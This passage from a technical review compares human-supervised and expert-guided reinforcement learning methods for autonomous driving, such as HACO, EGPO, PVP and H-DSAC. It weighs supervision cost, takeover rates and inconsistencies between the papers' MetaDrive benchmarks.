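The expert can also train in a simpler simulator than the learner. One of Zhou and colleagues' experts trained for 200,000 steps in Highway-Env, and its learner then trained for 300,000 in CARLA. Their PPO learner without an expert trained for the same total of 500,000 steps, all in CARLA. The learner with the expert completed more of its trips with 40% fewer steps in CARLA, though it still had the expert's advice.

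A weak expert needs fewer training steps than a good one because its training can stop early. TS2C's learner converged within 200,000 steps even with its weak expert, so the designer might be able to skip most of the expert's training. Xue and colleagues don't report how many steps each expert took, so the size of this saving is unknown.

Human experts already know how to drive, but they have to supervise each learner separately. Ten HACO learners would take more than eight hours of supervision, plus the three-hour rests between sessions. Once a program can drive, it can supervise any number of learners at once.

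### Fewer takeovers or faster learning

Reducing takeovers does not necessarily save the supervisor any time. Suppose HACO's supervisor took over in 14% of steps instead of 28%, and the learner therefore needed 60,000 steps instead of 30,000. The supervisor would still drive for about 8,400 steps and would have to watch for 100 minutes instead of 50. In practice, HACO's learner did much worse when supervisors took over less often but for longer.

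The calculation changes if the person doesn't have to watch. In AGSA, for example, Xue and colleagues leave the person free between requests. If the person drives for $T$ steps of $\Delta t$ seconds after each request and spends $q$ seconds judging the result, then $m$ requests cost

$$m\,(T\,\Delta t + q)$$

seconds of human time, however far the learner drives in between. Here halving the number of requests really does halve the human effort, as long as the learner still learns and the gating agent misses no danger.

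More expert driving doesn't guarantee faster learning either. The Tianjin group gave four methods 50,000 steps each:

| Method | Steps of human driving | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 34,900 | 30% |
| Intervention Weighted Regression | 37,100 | 70% |
| PVP | 15,700 | 80% |
| H-DSAC | 14,800 | 83% |

The two methods that used the least human driving did best. Both train on the learner's own steps as well as the person's, and both mark the overridden actions as bad, so each minute of human driving yields more information.

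Each takeover also takes some practice away from the learner, which may be why EGPO did worse with a stricter switch.

A falling takeover rate can also overstate progress, because it depends on the surroundings. On the Tianjin campus, takeovers fell for 30,000 steps until more complex traffic made them rise again. If the group had kept to quiet roads, the vehicle would have appeared to need less supervision but would still have been unable to handle cyclists.

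### Why the figures do not rank the methods

Reported results conflict on how HACO and H-DSAC compare. Both reached a success rate of 83% in MetaDrive, and HACO appeared to need about 60% as much driving: it took 30,000 steps, with 8,316 steps of human driving, compared with 50,000 and 14,800 for H-DSAC. But in the PVP paper, PVP beat HACO by 86% to 14%, and the Tianjin group found that H-DSAC did at least as well as PVP. Together, those two findings suggest that H-DSAC should be far ahead of HACO.

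The rankings conflict because the tests differ, even though all of them use MetaDrive:

| | EGPO | HACO | TS2C | H-DSAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training scenes | 100 | 50 | 100 | 20 |
| Test scenes | 50 | 50 | 50 | 10 |
| Longest trip, in steps | 1,500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | no figure |
| What adds to the cost | collisions | collisions | collisions and leaving the lane | collisions |
| Reward for arriving | 20 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
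| Reward lost in a crash | none listed | none listed | none listed | 5 |
| Training runs | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

A slow driver might run out of time in HACO's test but still reach the destination in TS2C's. A car that drifts out of its lane adds to the cost in TS2C but not in the others, according to their stated definitions.

The length of a step may also differ between papers. Peng and colleagues equate 200,000 steps with 11 hours of driving, or 0.2 seconds per step. Li and colleagues equate 36,000 steps with one hour, or 0.1 seconds per step. EGPO's 15,000 steps with a person therefore took either 25 or 50 minutes, depending on the step length. If each of those steps lasted 0.2 seconds, EGPO with a person took half as many steps as HACO but the same amount of human time.

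Results for learners without expert help also vary between studies. Over a million steps, soft actor-critic had about 2,770 collisions in the HACO study and 7,940 in the H-DSAC study, while PPO had 24,340 and 45,120. A new method can look better or worse simply because its baseline was run with different scenes or settings.

The EGPO and HACO papers report identical test results for the constrained policy optimization baseline, with all six averages and spreads matching to the last decimal. Two separate experiments would be unlikely to produce this match, so the results appear to come from the same experiment. But the EGPO paper gives its training runs as roughly 200,000 steps, while the HACO paper lists a million for this baseline, and the two papers use different numbers of training scenes. At least one description is therefore probably wrong for this baseline, which makes its step count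 unreliable.

The results of the human experiments depend heavily on the individual supervisor. Each HACO experiment had only one participant, so one method could easily look better than another because its supervisor was more attentive. Repeating runs with the same person reduces the effect of chance in training but does not show how the method works with other people.

The evidence also comes largely from one group. Peng, Li and Zhou co-wrote the EGPO, HACO and TS2C papers and helped develop the MetaDrive simulator. Shared code makes their studies easier to compare, but any weakness in that code, or in how they tune the older methods, can affect all three. This makes the Tianjin group's repetition of PVP valuable. It reports 80% for PVP, close to the original 86%, but 30% for HG-DAgger, well above the 4% and 5% in the earlier papers.
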